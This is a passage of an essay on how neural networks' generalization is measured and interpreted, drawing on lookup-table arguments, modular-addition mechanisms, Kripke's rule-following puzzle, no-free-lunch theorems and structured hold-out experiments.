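These sizes are right only if the entries are unrelated, which isn't true of sums. Since 50 + 40 equals 40 + 50, a table for addition modulo 113 needs only 6,441 of its 12,769 entries, plus an instruction to put the smaller number first. Each row is also the row above it shifted by one place, so one row of 113 answers is enough, with an instruction to start at position b and move a places along, returning to the beginning after the last entry. Following that instruction is the same procedure as counting round a dial.

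Compressing a lookup table gradually turns it into a procedure, because each saving replaces some entries with an instruction. Even long addition contains a table of the 100 sums of two single digits, along with rules for lining up columns and carrying. The size reply shows only that a small device with wide coverage must have used some regularity in the target function. It doesn't show which regularity, or whether the device will be right outside the domain.

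McDermott gives an example of the same process in conversation, in which the judge types "My name is Pradeep" and says that a question about it will come later. Block's table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. Storing the name in a single slot merges all these branches. Block suggests that tricks might shrink his machine to a possible size, but McDermott insists that the machine must stay exhaustive. Anyone who added enough tricks to make it fit would have to solve the ordinary problems of artificial intelligence, and the machine would no longer be obviously trivial.

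McDermott's main argument instead starts with a program and turns it into a table. A computer that runs for a limited time can pass through only finitely many states, so an automatic process could unfold its program into a tree with a branch for every possible input. If the program were a correct model of a person's mind, the result would be Block's machine, and no team of writers would have had to imagine the conversations. McDermott sees the unfolded version as an optimized form of the original program and thinks we should credit it with the same mental states.

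This undermines Block's remark that the machine only echoes its programmers, because nobody thought of these replies in advance. It is less convincing as a defence of tables in general. Someone could run a correct adding program on all 12,769 pairs and save the outputs in a table. The table would contain the answers but not the steps that produced them, so a person who believes that the steps are what make something addition would say that the table does not add.

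### Different mechanisms with the same coverage

Even if a network's size rules out a lookup table, several compact procedures may remain possible. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) studies a transformer trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. The input is a list of conditions such as "x or y" and "y or not z", and the task is to say whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. Some methods solve this problem in a time that grows only moderately with its size, but the network had learned to check the possible choices. This works with at most five variables, which allow at most 32 choices, but each further variable doubles the number. A network that used one of the efficient methods could have exactly the same coverage on these inputs, so telling the two apart would require examining the mechanism or testing with more variables.

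The modular-addition network provides a more detailed case. Nanda and colleagues found that it adds by trigonometry. Choose a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113, and place each number a on a circle at the angle wa. The network then works in three steps:

1. It turns the inputs into points on the circle, (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
2. It multiplies these coordinates together to get the point for the sum, using the identities cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
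3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos w(a+b−c). The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct remainder.

Adding on a circle gives the remainder after division by 113. With k = 1, 100 and 50 add up to 150 steps round a circle of 113, which ends at the same place as 37 steps. A single circle separates the answers only slightly, because 37 scores 1 and 38 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles with different values of k. If it also used k = 40, 38 would score −0.61 on that circle, and the totals would be 2 for 37 and 0.39 for 38.

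Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock and its rival the Pizza. The Pizza method also starts with two points on a circle, but it takes their average, which lies inside the circle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out the algebra. The midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) ).

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, but it points the opposite way when the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle gives the full angle of the sum and also removes the reversal, because half a turn becomes a full turn. The score for each answer c is then |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c). Zhong and colleagues point out that this method needs only absolute values, which a network's standard units compute easily, whereas the Clock needs multiplication.

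The extra factor affects how strongly each circle favours the right answer. With k = 1, the numbers 0 and 56 lie almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre and the factor is 0.014. With k = 2, the factor for the same pair is 0.9996. A Pizza network with several circles can therefore get every pair right. Its coverage is then the same as a Clock network's. Its scores follow a different pattern, though, so someone who recorded all 113 scores could distinguish the two methods without looking inside the network. Coverage doesn't reflect this difference, partly because it counts only the highest-scoring answer.

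Later work disputes whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, grouped all the neurons that take part in one representation and studied each group's overall shape, across hundreds of circuits. They found equivalent shapes in the architectures associated with the Clock and the Pizza, and concluded that both run the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common method, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly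 spaced candidates, and several groups together single out one.

These findings are compatible with real differences in the individual operations, which *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* acknowledges. As with Seiller's two versions of Euclid's method, whether the networks use the same algorithm may depend on the level of detail. Defenders of the mechanism view therefore have to specify which level counts, and they need an exact answer if they hold that a network has learned addition only when it follows one particular procedure. Block's version doesn't need an exact answer, because both networks do something much richer than searching a list.

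Claims about mechanisms also need evidence. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues compared each part of the network with the matching step of the proposed method, but did not test whether small errors build up over several steps. Palumbo and colleagues ran that check and report that the account passes. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by running the relevant layer on every possible input, so part of the evidence about the mechanism was a complete test of behaviour. Using a network's internals to prove how accurate it is on untested inputs is a further, harder task.

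### Exactness at inference

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much stricter criterion, under which a system generalizes beyond its training distribution only if the representation it uses to answer is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. The representation's parts and operations must correspond to those of the process, preserving all the relations between them, on every admissible input. A program that multiplies x by itself is equivalent to squaring, apart from rounding, but a curve fitted to examples of x² is not, however closely it matches them.

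The main evidence for this view comes from networks that output a number. A common type, built from units called ReLUs, can only produce graphs made of straight segments. If it learns x² from examples between −3 and 3, it can follow the curve closely there, but beyond 3 it continues in a straight line, close to 6x − 9. At x = 6 that gives about 27, where the right answer is 36. A network with smoother units did no better far outside the training range and gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000. But when the target is |x|, which consists of two straight lines, a ReLU network trained on a range that includes the corner is almost perfectly accurate at any distance. This contrast is the strongest part of the case, because if the failures came from too little data or poor training, success would not depend so closely on whether the network can represent the target exactly.

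Rocha and colleagues also argue that the errors in approximations can grow when stages are combined. Suppose each stage of a calculation introduces an error of up to 0.0001 and can double any error it receives. After twenty stages, the bound on the total error is about 105. Exact stages add no error, however many there are. This is a reason to care about exactness even when a single step looks perfect.

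The criterion is harder to defend as a general test. Rocha and colleagues say they have not proved it, and they limit their argument about straight lines to networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalization (rescaling of internal values). The argument therefore does not cover the modular-addition network, which chooses among 113 symbols.

It is also unclear whether that network meets the criterion. An ideal Clock is structurally equivalent to addition modulo 113, since turning through one angle and then another corresponds exactly to adding two numbers. A trained network has only approximate cosines, but it picks the highest score, so small errors need not change the answer. Rocha and colleagues say that forcing a fitted network to give a definite label doesn't make it exact, and by that standard the network fails. Yet they also say that the function computed must be exact, and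 that it doesn't matter how training found it. If the network is right on all 12,769 pairs, it computes exactly the target function and passes by this second standard.

A complete lookup table raises the opposite problem. Rocha and colleagues accept the system Tensor Logic, in its purely deductive setting, as exact over a fixed set of items. Tensor Logic works with arrays that list which items stand in a given relation. A full table of sums is such an array, with no fitted values and no wrong entries, so it seems to qualify too. The device that Block compares to a toaster might then meet the criterion while a network that has worked out thousands of answers it was never given fails it.

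Rocha and colleagues say their view would be refuted by a system that relies on a fitted approximation but agrees exactly with its target, without getting worse, on new kinds of input that an opponent chose to make it fail. The target must also be one that straight segments cannot represent. High accuracy on an ordinary test of new inputs would not be enough. Nobody could establish such agreement on an unlimited domain by testing alone. A network that is right on every cell of a finite table comes closer, because an opponent has no pair left to choose, but a defender of the criterion can reply that a random split of one table never presented the network with a new kind of input.

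## The view that coverage depends on who sets the test

Whoever sets a test chooses the target, the weighting and how to read the network's output, and each choice can greatly change the coverage score.

### Plus and quus

The best-known argument about the target comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a person has only ever added numbers below 57, and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, "quus":

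x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

Every sum in the person's past fits quus as well as it fits addition, so perhaps someone who wants to go on as before should answer 5. (Nelson Goodman's "grue" is a similar puzzle about colour words.)

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two ways in which 125 can be correct. Nobody, including the sceptic, disputes that it is the sum of 68 and 57. It may also be the answer that fits what the person meant by "plus", and the sceptic asks what fact makes it fit. The sceptic asks this even after granting a perfect memory of everything the person has done and thought.

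The network's training data rule out quus, because about three quarters of the 3,830 training pairs include a number of 57 or more. But it is easy to define a function that fits the data, such as one that equals addition modulo 113 on the training pairs and 5 on all others. If this function is the target, a network that adds perfectly has about 0.9% coverage, because it is right only on the roughly 79 held-out pairs whose sum is 5. A lookup table that answers 5 whenever it has no entry has 100% coverage. If the target is addition, the two scores are reversed.

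One objection is that the training answers came from an addition program, which would also have produced the answers to the held-out pairs. For practical purposes this settles the matter, but it is a fact about the program and the people who wrote it. The network received only 3,830 answers. When people label the data by hand, there may be no such program.

### Whether dispositions settle the target

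A natural reply to the sceptic is that people mean addition if they *would* give the sum for any numbers they were asked about. The criterion treats networks similarly. Kripke raises three objections to this reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls the problems of finitude, error and normativity.

The finitude problem is that most numbers are too long for anyone to take in before dying, so nobody has a disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. The error problem is that some people make systematic mistakes. Smith, for example, never carries, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith is adding badly, but if his dispositions fix what he means, he is computing some other function perfectly. The normativity problem is that a disposition determines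 what a person will answer, while the meaning of "plus" is supposed to determine what the person should answer. Kripke thought that almost all the objections reduced to the normativity problem.

Defenders of dispositions usually idealize them, saying that a person with a longer life and extra brain matter would give the sum of any two numbers. Kripke answers that nobody knows what such a person would do, and that they might go mad or start to behave like a quadder. Simon Blackburn compares the case to a fragile glass, which would break if struck on Alpha Centauri even though nobody can get it there. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri with its physical make-up unchanged, whereas adding large enough numbers might take a brain the size of the universe. A person with such a brain could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we don't credit anyone with the potential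 to be world champion on those grounds.

Excluding mistakes is just as hard. In *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, Lane imagines a speaker, Gertrude, who sometimes gives an answer that is one too high and sneezes whenever she hears "57". Saying that she means addition if she would give the sum *all else being equal* assumes what it was meant to explain, because her odd reactions seem to have nothing in common except that they aren't the sum. Jared Warren tries to avoid this problem by counting only stable answers in normal situations, when the speaker isn't drunk or exhausted. The Stanford entry objects that a clear-headed speaker who reliably gives sums might still mean some other function and be reliably wrong.

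Some of these difficulties disappear for a network with fixed weights. A computer can run the modular-addition network on all 12,769 pairs, so nobody has to imagine a larger one, and the network is never tired or drunk. (For unlimited domains the finitude problem remains, although He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, offer a theorem about certain learners as an answer to it.)

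Identifying errors is no easier. Suppose a network always outputs 36 for (100, 50). Its weights may show how it arrives at 36, but not whether 36 is a mistake. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, similarly argues that an ordinary computer's behaviour can't show whether "125" is correct addition or a malfunction in a machine that is supposed to quadd. Stabler, in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, defends the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function. If that defence succeeds, there is a fact about which function the network computes, but to score the network we also need to know which function it was supposed to compute.

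The normativity problem takes a mild form here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he meant only a conditional "should": if you intend to keep to what you meant by "plus", you should answer 125. Similarly, whether the network should answer 37 to (100, 50) depends on someone choosing addition modulo 113 as the test.

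### Simpler functions and shared practice

David Lewis thought the sceptic overlooks a real difference between adding and quadding. Quadding switches to doing something else when the numbers get big, so quus is a less natural thing to mean than plus. The tailored target is much less natural than quus, because stating it takes a list of 3,830 pairs. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions.

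*Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) uses symmetry to define more precisely what counts as going on consistently for functions on lists. Deleting every 3 from a list and then reversing it gives the same result as reversing it and then deleting every 3. A function that reversed lists of up to 20 items and left longer ones unchanged would fail this test. Modular addition has a similar symmetry, since raising either input by 1 raises the answer by 1 (with 112 followed by 0). If we require the target to have this symmetry, a single training pair determines all 12,769 answers and rules out the tailored function.

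Training may favour simple or symmetric functions, as weight decay seems to, so simplicity and symmetry can help explain which function a network computes. But they don't make that function correct. The simplest rule that fits the examples can be wrong, as irregular English plurals such as "children" show.

In his own solution, Kripke stops looking for a fact about the individual. Other people may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and if his mistakes aren't bizarre. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) find this difficult to apply to language models, because other speakers keep correcting a person, while a model under test is compared only with a benchmark, an unchanging record of judgments about fixed cases. They add that the shared practice determines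 which answer is correct but doesn't show what ability produced it.

This is the reply that best fits the testing of networks. People who can add agree on the answers to the 8,939 held-out pairs, so in practice nobody disputes the target. But accepting this reply means accepting that the target comes from those people and not from the network.

### Averaging over every target

Kripke's sceptic needs only one rival to addition, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem applies to all the rivals together. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, studied error outside the training set, which is 1 minus coverage. Loosely stated, he showed that for any two learning algorithms, each can be expected to do better than the other on equally many targets. This holds when answers are scored only as right or wrong. Wolpert notes that other scoring rules, such as squared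 error, allow some distinctions between algorithms.

A small example shows why. Let the inputs be strings of three binary digits, so that there are eight, and let every answer be 0 or 1. The training set gives the answers for six of them:

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These fit the rule "answer 1 if the number of 1s is odd". The remaining inputs, 110 and 111, can be labelled in four ways. The next table gives the coverage of three learners that answer every training input correctly. On the new inputs, one follows the rule, one gives the opposite answers, and one always answers 1.

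| Right answers for 110 and 111 | Follows the rule (0, 1) | Reverses it (1, 0) | Always answers 1 (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0, 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1, 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Half of the targets agree with whatever a learner answers for 110, and half agree with whatever it answers for 111. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that every target on which a learner does well has an inverse on which it does badly. The same counting applies to the modular table, where each answer to a held-out pair agrees with one in 113 of the possible targets. A network that adds perfectly therefore has an average coverage of 1/113 across these targets, the same as a lookup table.

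Cross-validation is the standard practice of holding back part of the training data, trying several algorithms on it and choosing the best. Wolpert concludes that, averaged over all targets, choosing the worst does equally well. He also concludes that even if a learner had a large training set, made few errors on it and could choose from only a limited range of functions, we cannot infer without further assumptions that it will probably do well on untrained inputs.

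The usual reply is that real targets aren't drawn uniformly at random. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) points out that weighting all targets equally means assuming that the right answers are random and there is nothing to learn, as in the modular table filled with random numbers. A weaker claim still holds, that any algorithm which works from data alone needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some targets over others, and will do badly where that preference is wrong.

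*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) quantifies this. A learner's expected success depends on how well it is aligned with the probabilities of the targets given the training set. In the binary example, suppose the odd-number rule has a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three targets has a probability of 0.1. Expected coverage is then 80% for the learner that follows the rule and 20% for the one that reverses it, while the one that always answers 1 stays at 50%.

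*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that unequal probabilities aren't enough by themselves. If the odd-number rule and its reverse each have a probability of 0.5, every learner again scores 50%. Probabilities that favour simple targets do help. The paper describes an algorithm that does well on any target whose complexity grows slowly enough compared with the number of inputs, as long as the training data are good. It argues that choosing the training inputs at random usually makes the data good.

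The theorem gives less support than it may seem to for the view that coverage depends on the test, because it compares learning algorithms over all possible targets, whereas a coverage score belongs to one trained network and one target. A report that a network got 8,939 held-out sums right is not a claim about average performance over all targets. The theorem does give a reason not to call a training procedure good at generalizing without naming the targets. For example, Power and colleagues' networks filled in the division table but failed on x³ + xy² + y.

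### The expected pattern of use

The weighting is a more ordinary problem, which software engineers have long handled by stating a program's reliability relative to an operational profile. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defines this as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". A profile lists the operations that users will ask for, with the probability of each. Briand (2010), in *INF4290 SRE*, teaches testers to draw their test cases at random from such a model, because a claim about reliability in the field requires test conditions like those in the field. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) reports that the reliability of a large industrial system in its beta test differed from what its engineers expected, which they attributed to a different pattern of use.

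A network's coverage depends on how much the test counts each input. Suppose a modular-addition network gets every pair right except the untrained pairs in which both numbers are below 10. A random split leaves about 70 such pairs, so the network's coverage is 99.2% if all untrained pairs count equally. But coverage is only 10% for a user who mostly adds small numbers, if nine in ten of the untrained pairs they enter have both numbers below 10.

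Leaving the training inputs out of the test is also a choice about how to weight inputs. A lookup table that gets 79 held-out pairs right has a coverage of 0.9%, but it answers 30.6% of all pairs correctly when the training pairs are included. A user whose questions often repeat the training data would care about the second figure. The criterion is meant to detect learning, not usefulness, so it uses the first.

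### A lookup table that scores 100%

Even when the target and the weighting are settled, some methods of reading the answers off the network compute part of those answers themselves. Janati and colleagues demonstrated this with their lookup table of 3,830 training pairs.

They were checking a common method for studying networks that add. The method treats a network's internal activity as a pattern over the 113 × 113 grid of input pairs (a, b) and splits that pattern into waves, each with a frequency k in a and a frequency l in b. A filter then keeps only the waves with k = l, which depend only on a + b, and the researcher tests whether the network still gets the right answers.

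Janati and colleagues prove that this filter does something very simple. It replaces the activity at (a, b) with its average over the 113 pairs (a + t, b − t), which are the pairs with the same sum modulo 113. The averaging multiplies each wave by

(1/113) × the sum of exp(2πi(k − l)t/113) for t from 0 to 112,

which is 1 if k = l and 0 otherwise.

Suppose (100, 50) is a held-out pair. The filter has this effect on the lookup table:

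1. For a training pair, the table gives the right answer a score of 1 and the other 112 answers a score of 0. For any other pair, including (100, 50), every answer scores 0.
2. There are 113 pairs with the remainder 37, including (0, 37) and (1, 36). About 34 of them are training pairs, and each of these gives 37 a score of 1.
3. Averaged over the 113 pairs, 37 scores about 0.3 and every other answer scores 0, so the filtered table answers 37.

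On one split, the plain table got 79 of the 8,939 held-out pairs right, and the filtered table got all of them right. The same happened on the other four splits. The method fails only if some remainder has no training pair, and the chance of that on a random split is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The information about (100, 50) comes from the filter, not the lookup table, because whoever designs the filter has to specify which pairs have the same sum, and that is the rule the test was meant to detect. Filtering also works when there is no rule. If the 113 × 113 table held random numbers, and a program averaged over all the pairs with the same assigned answer, a lookup table would again score 100%, provided each answer occurred at least once in training.

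Filtered accuracy can mislead people about real networks. In one of Janati and colleagues' training runs, filtered accuracy at step 3,000 was 95.14% over the whole grid, while the network itself got 0.30% of the held-out pairs right. Anyone who looked only at the first figure might have concluded that the network had already learned to add. Stricter filters don't remove the problem. A lookup table with slightly rescaled entries got every pair right when the filter kept only the constant part of the pattern and one frequency, whichever of the 56 frequencies that was.

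Other ways of reading a network provide less information about the answers. Janati and colleagues also fitted a new final layer to the networks' internal activity, using only the training pairs and no grouping by sum. The new layer got at most 1.12% of the held-out pairs right on networks that had merely memorized, and at least 99.40% on networks that generalized. It also got at least 98.20% right on five networks whose own accuracy had collapsed. Whether those five still "had" addition depends on whether the original final layer is part of what is being tested. Under the definition of coverage it is, because h(x) is the network's own answer.

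### What the tester cannot choose

Coverage is still a fact about the network once somebody has fixed the target, the domain, the weighting and the way of reading the output. People who disagree about Kripke will then count the same number of correct answers. Switching from addition to the tailored target lowers an adding network's coverage from 100% to under 1% without changing any of its 12,769 answers. A network that is right on every untrained pair has 100% coverage under any weighting.

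The tester does have to fix the target before looking at the answers. *Statistical Learning Theory* points out that any network makes no errors if the target is its own outputs, so a tester who chose the target afterwards could give any network a perfect score. Janati and colleagues chose addition modulo 113 before training, and five of their networks matched it on all 8,939 held-out pairs. The tailored function fits the training data just as well, but anyone who relied on it would have expected the answer 5 for every held-out pair.

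## Which untrained inputs count within the training range

A random split leaves almost every held-out pair next to at least one training pair. On the 113 × 113 grid, (100, 50) has eight neighbours, from (99, 49) to (101, 51). If a random 30% of the grid goes into training, the chance that it includes none of the eight is about 6%. At 70%, the chance is about 1 in 15,000. In ordinary addition, a learner could get 100 + 50 by averaging the answers to 99 + 50 and 101 + 50, without having a method that works further from the training pairs.

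Some held-out pairs are even closer to the training data because they are training pairs in reverse order, which have the same answer since a + b equals b + a. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) reports that, for addition modulo 61 with a third of the table in training, between 798 and 827 of the 2,494 held-out pairs were reversed training pairs, depending on the split. Similarly, looking up each pair in both orders would raise a lookup table's coverage for addition modulo 113 from under 1% to about 30%.

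*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) describes a simple program that adds two-digit numbers by looking up column steps recorded from the training sums, for example that 7 and 8 with no carry give 5 and a carry of 1. Only 200 such steps exist, and a random 80% of the 10,000 sums contained every step needed for the rest, so the program got all the held-out sums right. It got none right on three structured hold-outs, each of which deliberately left a block of related sums out of training. One of these left out certain pairs of units digits. When Shintani let the program treat 7 + 8 and 8 + 7 as the same step, it scored 85% on that hold-out and 70% on another, but still 0% on the third, which tested long chains of carries.

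Shintani concludes that we learn little from a random split once training contains every column step. But the program uses the ordinary school method and fails on the units digits only because its table of single-digit sums has gaps. A child who had never learned 7 + 8 would fail too. A structured hold-out can therefore be unfair if it removes something the method needs.

### Removing a square of pairs

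*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models depend on nearby training pairs. The experiments mostly used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, fine-tuned on five tasks. The tasks were ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 99, addition modulo 113, addition in base 9, computing a + 2b + 3, and a word problem that gives the number of heads and legs on a farm and asks how many rabbits and chickens there are.

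For each task they compared two ways of splitting the data. In one, they trained the model on a random 70% of the examples, and it got all the others right. In the other, they trained it on everything except a square block. For ordinary addition, this block held the 441 pairs in which both numbers lie between 40 and 60. The training data now included over 95% of the examples, and every number still appeared in it, but the model was right only near the edges of the block. Its accuracy collapsed towards the middle, leaving a "hole" in the map of correct answers.

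Hu and colleagues call this case-based reasoning, in which a model's answer depends on similar cases in its training data. A model that reasons by rules should do equally well however they split the data, provided that training contains what the rule needs. Several variations support their reading. In ordinary addition, a block with sides of 10 left no hole, and accuracy fell as the block grew. Holes still appeared when they moved the block, when they repeated some training examples to make every number equally common, and when they extended the range to 500 and enlarged the block to match.

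The results for larger models are less clear:

| Model | Task | Random split | Inside the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, trained from scratch | Base-9 addition, numbers below 100 | 92% | 30.2% |
| GPT-3.5, trained further | Base-9 addition, numbers below 700 | 99.98% | 97.51% |

Hu and colleagues also count GPT-3.5 as case-based because its errors cluster in a small hole, but that seems too harsh. The square had sides of 300, so many of its pairs were far from any training pair, and the model still got 97.5% of the sampled sums right. However, its earlier training may have included base-9 sums. When Hu and colleagues started from the ordinary pretrained Llama-2-7B instead of training it from scratch, they found no clear hole. A hole appeared when they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, which made earlier exposure unlikely. All these models date from 2023 or earlier,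 so the scores are weak evidence about current language models.

Training a model to write out the steps changed which sums it got wrong. GPT-2 trained to add column by column got 42 + 43 right but 47 + 48 wrong. The second sum needs the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and every sum with that step was in the block left out of training. Like Shintani's program, the model failed because it lacked a step rather than nearby examples. But a person who knows that 4 + 4 is 8 can add the carried 1 without having seen the three numbers together.

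Hu and colleagues also repeated the experiment on small networks of the kind that grok, using addition modulo 59 and the settings with which Zhong and colleagues had found the Clock and the Pizza. Trained on a random 80% of the pairs, such a network reaches 100% accuracy on the rest. Hu and colleagues instead left out a square containing about 8% of the pairs and trained five networks on the other 92%. Accuracy on the missing pairs rose late in training, as in other grokking experiments, but all five networks had holes.

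This result doesn't show that a network trained on a random split has failed to learn addition. Such a network gets the pairs in the middle of the grid right, whereas the networks with holes are different networks with different training sets. The square shows that the training procedure finds a general method only from some selections of pairs. (Removing a single pair would leave its neighbours in place and so ask a different question.)

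The holes are also not inevitable. In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the test on two language models with about a billion parameters each. OLMo-1B is a standard transformer, and FANformer-1B computes sines and cosines inside its attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input. Both models fitted their training pairs almost perfectly, for addition modulo 113 and for a + 2b + 3. In the square, OLMo-1B's accuracy fell to nearly zero, while FANformer-1B had no obvious hole.

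The pairs outside the square therefore contain enough information for at least one kind of learner to fill in the square. FANformer had an advantage in modular addition because the Clock method is built from sines and cosines. That doesn't explain its success on a + 2b + 3, whose answers don't repeat in cycles.

### Facts never combined in training

The square removes pairs that are close together on the number line, but many tasks have no such line. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, instead withheld combinations of facts. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on made-up facts and on conclusions that follow from them, in two tasks:

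- **Composition** chains two facts. From "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it follows that Barack's wife was born in 1964.
- **Comparison** sets two facts side by side. From the ages of two people, it follows which of them is older.

The composition task had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts. Every fact appeared in training by itself. For 95% of the facts, training also included a random selection of the conclusions that follow from combining them. It included no conclusions drawn from the remaining 5%. Wang and colleagues could then test two kinds of untrained input: new conclusions from facts that had appeared in other combinations, and conclusions from facts that had never been combined in training. The comparison task had the same design, with 10% of the facts kept out of all training comparisons.

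Both networks grokked on new conclusions of the first kind. The composition network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on these held-out conclusions was at most 9.2%. Its accuracy approached 100% after about fifty times as much training. But it scored zero on facts never combined in training, even after two million steps. The comparison network succeeded on both kinds.

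To find out why, Wang and colleagues swapped internal activity between inputs. In the composition network, the lower layers look up the first fact and find Michelle, and the upper layers then look up when Michelle was born, so the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact. Storing a fact there lowers the training loss only if the fact is the second step of some training conclusion. The comparison network looks up both facts at once in its lower layers, where every fact is stored, and then compares them.

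This is a stronger objection to random hold-outs than the square. Both networks did almost perfectly on the random hold-out, so that score could not have revealed the difference. The harder test was also fair, because training supplied every fact the answer required. Anyone who knows whom Barack married and when Michelle was born can combine those facts without having seen either one combined with another. The failure also depends on the architecture. Wang and colleagues found that a version whose layers share weights, so that a fact stored for one layer is available to others, did better on the uncombined facts.

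### Inputs within reach of a swap

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, ask which untrained inputs a learner could answer just by swapping input parts that behave alike. They call this pattern matching and define its limit precisely enough for a program to compute it from the training set.

Suppose each input has three symbols. A hidden first step turns the first two symbols into an intermediate result, and a second step combines that result with the third symbol to give the answer. In symbols, f(x1, x2, x3) = f2(f1(x1, x2), x3). The learner sees only inputs and answers, and its training set has six entries:

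| Input | A B P | C D P | A B Q | C D Q | A B R | E F S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Compare two fragments that occupy the same positions, and list the contexts in which training includes both. A B and C D share two contexts, P and Q.
2. Call the fragments equivalent if they share at least k contexts and give the same answer in all of them. A B and C D are therefore equivalent for k = 1 and k = 2, but not for k = 3.
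3. Link any two possible inputs that differ only by a swap of equivalent fragments. For k = 2, this links C D R to A B R.
4. Starting from the training inputs, follow the links as far as they go. The k-coverage is the set of all inputs reached, including the training inputs themselves.

The untrained input C D R is in the 2-coverage, and the swap predicts the answer 8. E F P is outside the k-coverage for every k, because E F shares no context with any other fragment. The hidden first step might give E F and A B the same result, but the training set contains no evidence of this.

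k-coverage is a property of the dataset, unlike coverage, which is a network's score. k-coverage is the same for every network trained on those six entries, and anyone can calculate it before training starts.

To test whether coverage predicts success, Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on tasks with this two-step structure. They used 50 symbols and filled in both hidden steps at random, so that a model could not exploit regularities such as a + b = b + a. With 5,000 training examples, every test input made from familiar steps was in the 1-coverage, but one shared context was not enough in practice. With 10,000 examples, accuracy rose with the number of shared contexts that supported the necessary swaps, and accuracy on inputs with few such contexts improved late or not at all. The models answered nearly all of these inputs correctly with about 20,000 examples.

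Accuracy outside the k-coverage stayed at about 1 in 50, the rate for guessing, however long training lasted. The models could only guess, because those test inputs required entries of a random table that training had never revealed. The pattern inside the k-coverage is therefore more informative. Chang and colleagues also proved that the number of training examples a pattern matcher needs must grow roughly as n to the power 2.5 − 0.5/k, where n is the number of symbols. For k = 2, this power is 2.25. They measured 2.26, and the result hardly changed between models of 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

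A learner may therefore need only substitution to score highly inside the k-coverage. Substitution takes more than a lookup table, and Chang and colleagues found that successful models represented fragments with the same intermediate result in similar ways. But a learner that only substitutes has no basis for answering E F P, which it could work out if it knew the first step as a general rule.

For the modular-addition network, the k-coverage is just the 3,830 training pairs. Adding the same second number to two different first numbers never gives the same sum, so no two numbers count as equivalent and no swap adds a new pair to the coverage. The network's success on the other 8,939 pairs must come from something other than swapping fragments. Chang and colleagues name two further sources of generalization: properties that hold for all inputs (such as a + b = b + a) and the reuse of one operation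 at several steps.

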